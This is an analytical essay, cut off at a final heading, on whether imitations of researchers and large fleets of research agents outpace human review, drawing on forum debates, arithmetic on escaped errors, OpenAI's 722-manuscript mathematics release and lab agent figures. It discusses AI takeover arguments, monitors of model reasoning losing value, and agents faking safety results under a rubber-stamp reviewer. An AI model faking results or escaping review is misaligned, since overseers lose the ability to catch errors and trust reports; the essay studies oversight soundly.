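# When an imitation of a researcher produces more than people can review

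## Why copying a trusted researcher does not copy the checks around them

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from records of the actions of a person or group, called the demonstrator. The resulting program, called the imitator, produces the outputs the demonstrator would produce in the same situation. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) treat both as policies, which are rules for picking the next action given everything that has happened so far. They write that whoever runs an imitator probably wants events to go much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting all along.

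An imitator of a researcher would receive what the researcher receives (a question, a dataset, a message from a colleague) and write what that researcher would have written. The computer scientist Michael Cohen sketched a way to build something like this in a forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). A group of people in a house with a computer would receive images, video and sound, and respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes would count as actions, and whatever they received between keystrokes would count as observation. A learning algorithm would then fit a policy to the record, and the developers would freeze the policy once they were satisfied with it.

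Part of the appeal is the amount of labour imitators could supply. Cohen was optimistic because imitators could run much faster than a human thinks and developers could make very many of them. He imagined using enough copies to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. When asked how many that would take, he was fairly sure seven billion would be enough and thought he might eventually be persuaded that a thousand would be. Another commenter wanted to imitate AI safety researchers and leave the remaining safety problems to the copies. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* describes a related thought experiment, in which developers train an AI to act exactly as a given alignment researcher would (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend).

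Imitating a researcher is also appealing because people have long experience with what researchers do and how they go wrong, but almost none with advanced machines. *Against mimicry*, an early essay on the idea, calls such a system a "copycat" and describes it as more sensible than it first appears, but seriously flawed.

Today's leading language models are only partly imitators. They begin as predictors of human text, but developers then apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn a reward, and use the original predictive model to keep the result from straying too far from it (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, 2025). A pure imitator of a researcher remains a proposal, and the case for it is best examined by assuming that it works.

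### The argument for trusting a copy

We call this the distributional-equivalence argument because it depends on two probability distributions being the same. It has three premises.

1. In a given situation, the imitator produces each possible output with nearly the same probability as the demonstrator would.
2. This match holds in the situations that the imitator meets in use, and not only in those from which it learned.
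3. The demonstrator, in those situations, seldom produces harmful outputs.

It follows that the imitator seldom produces harmful outputs either, and so deserves whatever trust the demonstrator has earned.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Let *h* be a situation, including its whole history, and let *B* be any set of outputs that someone would count as bad. Let D(*B*|*h*) be the probability that the demonstrator's output falls in *B*, and I(*B*|*h*) the same probability for the imitator. If the two distributions never differ by more than ε on any set of outputs, then I(*B*|*h*) is at most D(*B*|*h*) + ε. For example, if the demonstrator goes wrong 2% of the time and ε is 0.1 percentage points, the imitator goes wrong at most 2.1% of the time. The bound holds for every *B*, so nobody has to list the bad outputs in advance or write down what good research is. This makes imitation attractive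 compared with methods that need a formula for what people want.

In the discussion under his post, Cohen stated the matching premise that the imitators would output actions with "approximately the same probabilities" as humans. A formal result supports this for an idealised learner that starts with a set of candidate policies, gives the true one a probability above zero, and always adopts the candidate that is most probable given the data. With enough data, its predictions fall within any chosen margin of the truth, even for events far in the future. Cohen acknowledged that real systems only approximate such a learner. The 2022 paper gives a similar result for an imitator that can query its demonstrator, placing an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge.

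*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025, *AI Magazine*) considers the most extreme case, human extinction. It argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation on both counts, and easy to tell from a human. Training works against this outcome, because at each step the algorithm takes a past context and adjusts the network to assign more probability to what the human actually did there. Cohen and Hutter contrast this with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible.

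Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper answering six earlier arguments for the opposite conclusion. In one of them, David Krueger worried that "accomplish X in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner might settle on the simpler idea and plan more thoroughly than any human. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to fit the whole record, and that no human in any record has planned optimally if optimal planning includes taking over the world to guarantee success. When Cohen made a similar reply in the 2019 discussion, Krueger called it a very good argument but still imagined a dangerous period in training when a network has learned to plan but not yet to plan like a human. Another commenter there doubted that more training would make the imitator's values match human ones, because a partly trained imitator could also improve its score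 by getting better at predicting people.

These disputes about whether training produces a faithful copy are far from settled. But even if Cohen and Hutter are right on all six, their conclusion is only about extinction, and a researcher can do a good deal of lesser damage through an ordinary mistake. Their historical premise is also weaker than it seems. Nobody has ever controlled humanity, but we can't tell from the historical record who was unwilling and who was unable, and greater speed and numbers would change what a copied researcher is able to do.

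### What the match fixes and what it leaves free

An imitator could write ten thousand research proposals in a week, which no human has ever done, and still pass every comparison that the distributional-equivalence argument calls for, because each comparison covers one situation at a time. A policy takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action. It doesn't include how much time has passed, how many copies are running, or who reads the result, unless that information is in the observations.

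An escaped error is a mistake that takes effect because no check caught it. The number of escaped errors depends on the chance that any single output is bad, on the output rate (how many proposals or decisions a source produces in a given time) and on review capacity (how many items the available reviewers can check properly in that time). Of these, faithful imitation fixes only the chance that any single output is bad.

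Trust in researchers has never depended only on their own trustworthiness. Koskinen notes in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that teams now produce research that no single member could fully vouch for. The philosopher John Hardwig held that much of our knowledge ultimately rests on the trustworthiness of the members of such communities. To this Koskinen adds their training, their critical discussions and collective institutions such as peer review. A perfect imitator of a researcher inherits that person's trustworthiness, but it does not copy the sceptical co-authors and referees who check the researcher's work, and they still review at their old pace.

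How much checking an imitation reproduces depends on whom the developers choose to copy. Cohen chose a household, whose members can collaborate. If one of them habitually reads over another's work before it goes out, the record contains the effect of that reading, and a faithful imitator reproduces it. Developers could also copy the reviewers. Any checks outside the copied group, such as those by a journal, an ethics board or customers who complain, do not speed up with the imitation.

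Researchers also write differently when they expect a reader. A researcher who knows that a colleague will review a draft may leave a step unverified or include a bold suggestion for the colleague to challenge. This is sensible, since two people who divide the work this way get more done than one person who checks everything alone. But an imitator that learned from those drafts will make errors at the same rate even when no colleague is there to catch them. On the other hand, a researcher who knows that nobody will check may take more care, and a faithful copy with the same knowledge would too. It would be rash to guess the size of either effect, but an error rate measured on ordinary working drafts depends on both the researcher and the colleague expected to review the work.

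The mismatch of speeds came up in the 2019 discussion, though as a difficulty for training. In the version of the design under debate, the real people occasionally choose an action themselves. A questioner pointed out that the imitator might run so fast that the people could not see everything it had seen. Cohen withdrew one of his example tasks, learning new skills from a textbook, but maintained that the imitator could stay competent at the others even if people had time to review only the last hundred or so actions. Even if he is right, the imitator could stay competent while people miss a mistake it made a thousand actions earlier.

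*How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), an essay posted under the name joshc, describes both simulated researchers and AI output too large for a person to review, but in separate passages. In the first, a company trains a system to simulate particular members of its safety team. The simulated researchers do the equivalent of several years of work and conclude that the company should hand over to another AI. The essay argues that if the simulations are faithful, "the developer is done" and should defer to this conclusion, because the real people would have reached it too. In the second, AI agents, which are not stipulated to imitate anyone, perform 10,000 four-hour research tasks every 24 hours, equal to a thousand full-time working weeks, while a human holds the approve button. The essay calls the human a rubber stamp, meaning someone who approves work without examining it closely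 enough to find a mistake. This person would not know if the agents were faking safety results.

A faithful copy of an honest researcher would not fake results, but its faithfulness would not prevent honest mistakes.

### Ten proposals and ten thousand

Suppose a researcher makes 10 proposals a week and 2% of them are bad in some way that matters. Reviewers have 40 hours a week between them, so each proposal gets 4 hours, and a 4-hour review catches 80% of the bad ones. The researcher produces an average of 0.2 bad proposals a week, and reviewers miss 20% of those, or one every 25 weeks. That is about two a year, which leaves time to discover each one and repair the damage before the next.

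Now the institution replaces the researcher with exact copies. They make 10,000 proposals a week, and 2% are still bad, which is 200 bad proposals. The reviewers still have their 40 hours. The institution has four obvious options.

| Response | Time per proposal | Escaped errors a week | What happens to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the queue grow | 4 hours for 10 | 0.04 | 9,990 more proposals wait each week |
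| Review 10 and release the rest | 4 hours for 10, none for 9,990 | about 199.8 | Nearly everything takes effect unread |
| Divide the time equally | 14.4 seconds | 40 at the very best, up to 200 | Everything gets a glance |
| Act only on the 10 reviewed | 4 hours for 10 | 0.04 | 9,990 go unused; no gain in speed |

Letting the queue grow is safe for as long as everyone tolerates it. After one year, 519,480 proposals are waiting, and at 10 a week the reviewers would need about a thousand years to clear them. Nobody runs an institution that way for long, so in practice letting the queue grow only postpones one of the other responses.

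Dividing the 40 hours of review time equally gives each proposal 14.4 seconds. If a review that short caught as many bad proposals as a 4-hour review does, 40 a week would still get through. If it caught none, all 200 would. To get back to 0.04 a week, the reviewers would have to catch 99.98% of the bad proposals while spending 14.4 seconds on each proposal.

If the institution acts only on the proposals its reviewers have checked, it stays as safe as before but moves no faster. Quality might improve somewhat if it could pick out the ten best of the ten thousand proposals, but the reviewers have no capacity left to judge which those are. Picking the ten that look most exciting on a quick read may well select for mistakes that make a proposal look exciting.

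That leaves reviewing 10 proposals and releasing the rest, which raises escaped errors from 0.04 a week to 199.84. Escaped errors increase 4,996-fold while volume increases only 1,000-fold, because almost all proposals now go unreviewed and the share of bad ones that escape rises about fivefold, from 20% to 99.92%.

Let *k* be the factor by which output exceeds review capacity and *c* the share of bad items that a proper review catches. Starting from a point where reviewers could just keep up, the number of errors that escape review grows by a factor of (*k* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). This factor doesn't depend on the researcher's error rate, so it is the same for a careful person as for a careless one. It does depend on how good the reviewers were. When output is 1,000 times review capacity, escaped errors rise about 2,000-fold if reviewers caught half of the bad proposals, and about 20,000-fold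 if they caught 95%. An institution with excellent review therefore sees the largest proportional increase in escaped errors, and its good record from when reviewers could keep up is a poor guide to what will follow.

Imitating the researcher more closely does not help. With 9,990 proposals going out unread each week, bringing escaped errors back to 0.04 a week would require the copies to produce a bad proposal about four times in a million instead of twice in a hundred. They would then be 5,000 times more reliable than the researcher, and so no longer copies. Hiring more reviewers helps, but spending four hours on every proposal would take 40,000 reviewer-hours a week, the full-time work of a thousand people, and 40 errors would still escape each week.

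Forty errors among 10,000 proposals is the same proportion as before, and 9,800 good proposals a week are worth a great deal. Where harms and benefits simply add up, a thousand times the output with a thousand times the reviewing increases both a thousandfold, so the balance between them stays the same. Releasing proposals without review makes that balance worse, but even that might be worth accepting if each error did little harm and were easy to undo. An unchanged error rate is not enough where a single bad proposal can do damage that no number of good ones makes up for, or where later work builds on earlier work before anyone has found the flaw.

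The example also assumes that the bad proposals are independent mistakes, which is unlikely when they come from copies of one person. If the researcher has a blind spot, every copy has it, and all 200 bad proposals may rest on the same misconception. This clustering does not change the average number of bad proposals per week, but it makes the good weeks better and the bad weeks much worse. Reviewers who find the misconception once can search for it in the other proposals, but if they share it, they will miss every instance.

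### Whether good people stay good when they speed up

This arithmetic holds even if no copy turns hostile. People who have debated imitating humans have mostly argued instead about whether the original's character would survive the change in speed and numbers.

One commenter on Cohen's 2019 post argued that humans are reasonably benign when they have little power compared with others, but that a person or group put in an unusual position quickly stops being aligned with other people, or even with humanity as a whole. Imitators would learn from people in the mostly harmless position, and developers would then put far more computing power behind the same habits. The commenter expected the copies to become a clique hostile to actual humans. Another participant observed that an imitator would have to make plans in which it can duplicate itself, think faster by adding hardware and never get a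 hug, none of which appears in its training. Both objections are to the premise that the match with past behaviour, or the good behaviour itself, extends to the new situation, not to the claim that imitators can match past behaviour.

Cohen said the missing hug was why he would imitate a household. He responded to the concern about power by saying that the operators would have plenty of their own. They control what each imitator observes, so they can reward and punish it with almost no effort, and he thought that someone in that position could keep merely human-level intelligence in check, even across seven billion copies. He compared the task to maintaining a power structure over a vast number of humans, and he took history as evidence that this is possible. His questioner had not seen a very robust solution to that problem in history, and feared that running such a structure would corrupt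 the values of the real people at the top. When pressed on scale, Cohen relied on outside control, so his argument no longer rested entirely on the copies' likeness to decent people.

*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a forum post by an employee of the European AI Office writing in a personal capacity, states the optimistic view more fully. IABIED stands for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligent AI, and the post looks for a counter-example to that title. The author imagines billions of exact brain emulations of friends who are clever, cooperative and kind, running at 100 times human speed. Together they would probably soon surpass humanity in science, economics and war. The author thinks they would probably not kill everyone, because most people would not start killing if they discovered that they had become numerous.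 The post then replaces the emulations with AIs that are about as able and decent as the friends, and argues that they probably wouldn't kill everyone either.

The author proposes rules for the emulations rather than relying on good character alone. Every emulation would have to stop after twenty years of its own experience. Most of the population would be less than one such year from the original person, and a younger copy would monitor each older one. These rules form a system of review that grows with the population, unlike ordinary peer review, but almost all of the review happens within that population. At 100 times human speed, twenty years of experience pass in 73 days, so an outside observer would have about ten weeks to notice a problem with a given copy before its working life ended.

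One commenter on the post asked what would happen if some of a person's niceness depends in practice on dealing with other humans, since each copy would meet a human a thousand times less often and in a very different setting. The author agreed that a giant fast collective is not "normal conditions" and that good behaviour might fail to carry over, but stayed fairly optimistic. Another commenter pointed out that identical minds share blind spots, so even earnest benevolence could end in an unintended catastrophe. A third doubted the fresh copies, since text that led one astray might lead every new one astray in the same way. The author's post disputes only the claim that failure is more than 90% likely, and the author accepted that as an actual plan the collective would be "deeply irresponsible", with a worryingly high chance of disaster.

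The last reply on the page accepts that the copied researchers would have good character but raises a concern about their speed. Billions of very smart, very fast humans might decide to try building a superintelligence directly, as slower humans have, and reach the disaster in months instead of years.

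## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts at once, nearly all produced by an AI model it had not released. Checking fell behind, even though mathematics ought to be one of the easier subjects in which to catch a mistake. The whole argument is on the page, nobody has to repeat an experiment, and a computer can check some proofs line by line.

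The model does not imitate a particular mathematician, so its errors are not evidence of how often an imitation of a researcher would err. The case is useful because it shows what happened to review when OpenAI went from one result to hundreds in five months.

### One result in May, ten in August

The May result concerned the planar unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how often the same distance can occur among *n* points in the plane. Erdős believed he had found more or less the best arrangement. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements that do better, by a margin that grows as a power of *n* (Alberto, 2026, *The Month AI Conquered Math*).

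Few results are reviewed as thoroughly as this proof. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, OpenAI consulted Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to verify it and solicited a commentary from Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, and people rewrote the argument to make it clear. Mentat, a site that rates AI announcements, counts nine mathematicians, including Gowers, who vouched for the result in a paper. By August OpenAI could list five further papers that built on the result and, in doing so, tested it.

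On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results in a 249-page document, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's own prices. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of all ten results.

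Specialists who read the document over the following days complained about how it credited earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two of these complaints. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University found that the manuscript presented a key argument about packing spheres as new, though it had appeared in a 2016 paper of his. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge found that the central step of a result in group theory combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade, and it later amended the wording. Miller called the handling of credit misconduct, while Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit but that the company had not done so in its publicity. Readers caught the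 problem within about a week because there were only ten results to read.

In September the company announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem it addresses is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Later that month the company said an internal model had resolved more than 100 other open problems, but did not name them.

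### The October release

The October manuscripts came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company grouped the 722 manuscripts into 372 families on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A family can include a main result along with companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. Most results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions include a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. People edited the write-up of that result for readability.

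The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If that average holds for each family, the whole release took around 1,100 hours, and OpenAI could have run the problems in parallel. A mathematician who spent one working week on each family would need more than seven years. Mathematicians can share the work, but only a handful may be able to judge a given paper, and several other papers may need the same people.

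Finding the right papers to read also took time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. In *Slopocalypse*, a hostile blog post on a Columbia University mathematics site, the writer complains of scrolling through long lists of papers before realising that they were only a fraction of the total.

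The quality of the writing varied widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports both opinions. It also reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

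Sutherland's request matters for checking because someone reading an unchecked manuscript would want to know how often the model writes a convincing proof of something false. That rate can't be worked out from the published successes, whose 372 families amount to about 9% of the problems posed. The wording of the task makes the question more pressing. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) quotes a line from the prompt telling the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem is open. Such an instruction may well discourage the model from reporting that it got nowhere, as a human researcher could.

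### What the first readers found

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after publishing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that two others used. The company also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and updating a citation. It keeps earlier versions public, so anyone can see what changed.

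Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae, relying on Scientific American, credits outside experts. In both accounts, the error was found only after publication.

Of the 722 manuscripts, 17 (2.4%) were withdrawn or revised. This is only a lower bound on the error rate, because nobody checked a random sample in full. The mistakes were not all independent, since one error had spread across several manuscripts, which did not surprise Alex Townsend of Cornell University.

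Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a number theorist and an expert in Lean, went through 30 manuscripts in his own field. Seven of them impressed him as significant, and only one had formal verification, meaning that a computer had checked a version of its proof written in a formal language. Infobae takes these figures from an interview in New Scientist, in which Buzzard warned that acceptance by mathematicians would take time. His count gives some idea of the sorting needed before refereeing. An expert had to look at 30 papers to find seven that deserved close attention, and most of the work of checking those seven remained to be done.

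On 29 November Infobae still counted three withdrawals. It also reported, citing an article in The Conversation, that OpenAI had corrected other papers whose flaws invalidated their conclusions. Sutherland, who had not checked all the papers, made an informed guess that most of the results would prove correct or fixable and that some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three withdrawals in eight weeks could mean that the papers are mostly sound or that few people have yet read them closely.

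### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) says that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. The main way around this difficulty is formal verification, which has three stages in Lean.

1. A person or a program writes the definitions and the claim in Lean's language. Every term needs an exact meaning, usually one from a shared library of definitions.
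2. A person or a program writes the proof in the same language, including the small steps that a published paper would skip.
3. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step. It accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules from the definitions, from theorems it has already checked, and from a short list of basic assumptions.

The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or how long it is. It catches sign errors like the kind that invalidated the three manuscripts, which, according to thezvi, came from a cluster without Lean proofs. It is also fast. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the Navier–Stokes proof took about 88 hours to find and another 17 to formalise and verify. The capacity to review proofs for errors of logic can therefore grow along with output.

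Most of the October manuscripts did not have this protection. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted Lean proofs for 162 of the 722, or 22%. Infobae, citing the repository, gives about 42% of the main results. The two figures roughly agree if each of the 372 families has one main result, since 42% of 372 is 156. The Lean proofs would then mostly cover the main results and leave the companion papers unchecked. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half the results had come out without full verification. Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would still have been sixteen times as many results as in August, but readers could at least have started with proofs whose logic was sound.

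People also have to check what the kernel cannot, starting with whether the formal statement it certifies means what the paper claims. Suppose an author wants to prove something about all shapes of a certain kind but, through a slip in the definition, describes a kind of shape that cannot exist. Any claim about all such shapes is then true, because there are no exceptions, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Only a reader who knows the subject is likely to notice the faulty definition. Reading the definitions and the statement is usually much less work than reading the whole proof, so formalisation still saves a referee a lot of work.

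The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the two for Navier–Stokes and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but the computer never checked the argument that people will read in the paper.

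There was a similar gap in December, when OpenAI added six papers totalling 465 pages to the same repository. The papers claim a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that every smooth four-dimensional space with the basic form of a sphere is an ordinary smooth sphere. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* reports that the Lean proof covers only the central claim and uses a different argument from the papers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not run the Lean checks when it added the files. No independent mathematician had publicly confirmed the result by 5 December.

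Lean cannot check whether a result is new either. The August manuscripts passed the kernel but presented other people's ideas as original. In a worse episode in October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists those problems, pointed out that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in the existing literature, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. The proofs were valid, and Bloom could correct the claim at once because he knew the field.

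Specialists may also be unable to understand the proofs. Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. *"Matematicalipse"?*, Superinteressante's translation of her article, reports that he would have binned it if he were a journal editor. A correct proof that no specialist can follow settles a question but doesn't give mathematicians a method to use elsewhere, which is a large part of what they want from proofs.

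### Advice asked for and partly taken

Mathematicians had objected to OpenAI's way of publishing before October. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize for younger mathematicians, signed an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that they warned that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Infobae reports that more than 8,000 people signed a joint statement complaining that OpenAI had left no time for proper writing or for citing earlier work.

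Under this pressure, OpenAI helped assemble the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group published its recommendations on 29 September, a week before the release. The last row of the table comes from *Slopocalypse*, and the rest comes from Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* and Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

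| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Prompt publication through the usual academic channels | Published on GitHub and promised to explore sites that mathematicians run |
| The name of the model | Described it only as an internal frontier model |
| The prompts | Did not publish them, though one line is in circulation |
| The computing used | Gave an average, with no times for particular problems |
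| Formal proofs where possible | Supplied them for 162 of 722 manuscripts |
| Results that mathematicians can understand and check before research relies on them | Released everything together and promised to fund workshops |
| An end to testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Defended such tests as important and continued to announce results |

AGMAI stressed that its involvement was not an endorsement of the results, and it left mathematicians to judge how well OpenAI had followed its advice. *Slopocalypse* calls this a failure by the people best placed to judge. It also claims that OpenAI ignored the recommendations completely, which goes too far, since the company published many Lean proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning and figures on the number of problems attempted. But OpenAI did not release the prompts or the model, so nobody outside the company can repeat the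 process. Sutherland advised treating the claim that single agents solved these problems in one go as unverified until somebody can.

OpenAI said it published the papers to push the frontier of knowledge, enable further progress and be open about how it had obtained the results. It described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some unformalised results might have problems. Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed the day as the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. The Association for Human Mathematics considered the release a display of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company.

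Prompt publication and checking before use are both sensible requests. A company can satisfy both with ten results, but with 722 the two requests conflict. Holding the papers back until specialists had read them would have taken a long time and prolonged a situation that mathematicians had criticised in September, in which OpenAI claimed to have solved more than 100 problems but nobody could look at the proofs.

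### A proof held back

Three weeks later, OpenAI tried holding a result back. On 26 October it announced three more results, including a proof for any number of dimensions of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in. The earlier October batch had claimed only the four-dimensional case, so anyone who started checking that paper the day it appeared faced a far more general claim twenty days later.

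Another of the three results concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. OpenAI claimed its model had proved that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object, which is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. Hindustan Times reports that the company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private because they "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

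This was a gate, a point that an output cannot pass until a stated check is complete, but it held back only the proof. The claim was already public, and for about a month outsiders had no way to dispute it. The committee released the pages in November, citing the controversy over its secrecy. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on the same Columbia site as *Slopocalypse*, observes that the committee mainly checked whether the Lean proof agreed with the written claims, and that its assessments of two further parts were highly incomplete. The post also disputes the work's physical significance, though its author is clearly impatient with OpenAI. A committee that wants time to check would do better to hold the announcement along with the proof.

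Delay or error does fairly little harm here. A wrong proof waiting for a reader doesn't move money or change anyone's treatment, and an author can withdraw it the next day with a note. It does waste its readers' time, and it may discourage others from working on a problem they wrongly believe is solved. The greater danger is that later work will rely on it. In October, the model had already based two more manuscripts on the faulty one by the time OpenAI published all three.

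## AI laboratories running thousands of research agents

AI companies now hand much of the work on their next models to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor. Very little of this work comes with anything like a Lean proof. Developers trained the agents to complete tasks, not to imitate a particular researcher, and the agents make some mistakes that no researcher would. But Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on how many agents they run and how much of the output a person sees, which provide some real evidence about the mismatch between output and review.

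### A gap of ten thousand

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimated how much text automated researchers could write and compared it with how much people could read. Lermen assumed 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens a second. A token is the unit of text that a language model handles, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Together the agents would write 864 billion tokens a day, which Lermen rounded to a trillion.

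The comparison assumes 1,000 full-time researchers who do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. Each reads 600,000 words a week, so together they read about 86 million a day, averaged over all seven days. Lermen rounds this to 100 million. If one token counts as one word, the agents write 10,080 times as much as the researchers can read. The two roundings almost cancel out, so the published figure of roughly 10,000 is right for these inputs.

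Lermen expects the gap to widen because the world's computing capacity for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022. If the number of agents grows at the same rate and the number of readers doesn't change, the gap will grow 116-fold in the four years to September 2030 and pass a million.

The writing speed is probably too high. It comes from NVIDIA's announcement that its Blackwell chips had passed 1,000 tokens a second for a single user of one model, Llama 4 Maverick. A company serving 10,000 agents at once would probably run each one more slowly to get more total work out of the same chips. At 100 tokens a second, the gap falls to about 1,000. But the reading speed is also too high if reading means checking, because hardly anyone can check code or statistics at 250 words a minute. Cutting the reading speed to a tenth brings the gap back to 10,000.

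So 10,000 is a fair guess at how many times more text the agents would write than people could read, but the amount of unread text is a poor measure of supervision. A person who thought in words at 150 a minute throughout a 40-hour week would produce 360,000 words. A manager of ten such people would have time to read only 600,000 of their 3.6 million words. The team is still supervised, because the manager reads what it hands in, asks about anything that looks odd and relies on people to be honest about the rest. Most of an agent's tokens are also working notes, such as failed attempts and calculations that it later repeats correctly.

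Lermen's answer to the volume is to have other AI systems summarise the agents' work before people read it. At a compression of 10,000 to 1, an agent's day of 86 million tokens would become a report of about 8,600 words, far more than a human researcher hands in at the end of a day. But the summaries would have to contain what the reader would have wanted to know, and Lermen doubts that developers can count on this. Alignment research has yet to produce a trustworthy AI overseer. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning also lose their value if that reasoning is not what drives the model, or if future models stop reasoning in words.

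Faithful imitation would weaken this objection, because a copy of an honest researcher would summarise its work as honestly as the researcher does, and managers already rely on such summaries. But the copy would also leave out whatever the researcher wrongly considers unimportant.

### Counting finished results

For a copied researcher, it makes more sense to count finished results than words. This requires guessing how much agent time a result takes. At the large end, nine agents spent a combined 800 hours on a single research project in an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At the small end, an agent might make a minor code change or test one idea in an hour.

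The table keeps Lermen's figures of 10,000 agents and 1,000 reviewers. It assumes that the agents work around the clock, for a total of 1.68 million agent-hours a week. It also assumes that a proper review takes four hours whatever the size of the result, so the reviewers can check 10,000 results a week.

| Agent-hours per result | Results a week | Results per reviewer | Time available for each | Output as a multiple of review capacity |
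|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,680,000 | 1,680 | 1.4 minutes | 168 |
| 10 | 168,000 | 168 | 14 minutes | 17 |
| 100 | 16,800 | 17 | 2.4 hours | 1.7 |
| 800 | 2,100 | 2 | 19 hours | 0.2 |

The gap of 10,000 shrinks to 168 or less, and it disappears for projects the size of Anthropic's. When each result takes ten hours to produce, output is 17 times review capacity. If reviewers caught 80% of bad results when they could just keep up, the formula for escaped errors gives an 80-fold increase in the bad results they miss. That increase is serious, but much smaller than the word count suggests.

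The bottom row also makes review look most manageable, but a project of 800 hours contains many smaller results on which its conclusion depends, and a reviewer with 19 hours would have to choose which of them to check. The table also assumes one full-time reviewer for every ten agents. If the company had 50 reviewers instead of 1,000, even the large projects would arrive four times faster than the reviewers could check them. If the number of agents grew as Lermen projects, the large projects would exceed the capacity of all 1,000 reviewers 24-fold by 2030.

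Reviewers may also get worse at catching mistakes as they go. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation, in which people stopped double-checking a competent system after its first few outputs were right.

### What the companies report about themselves

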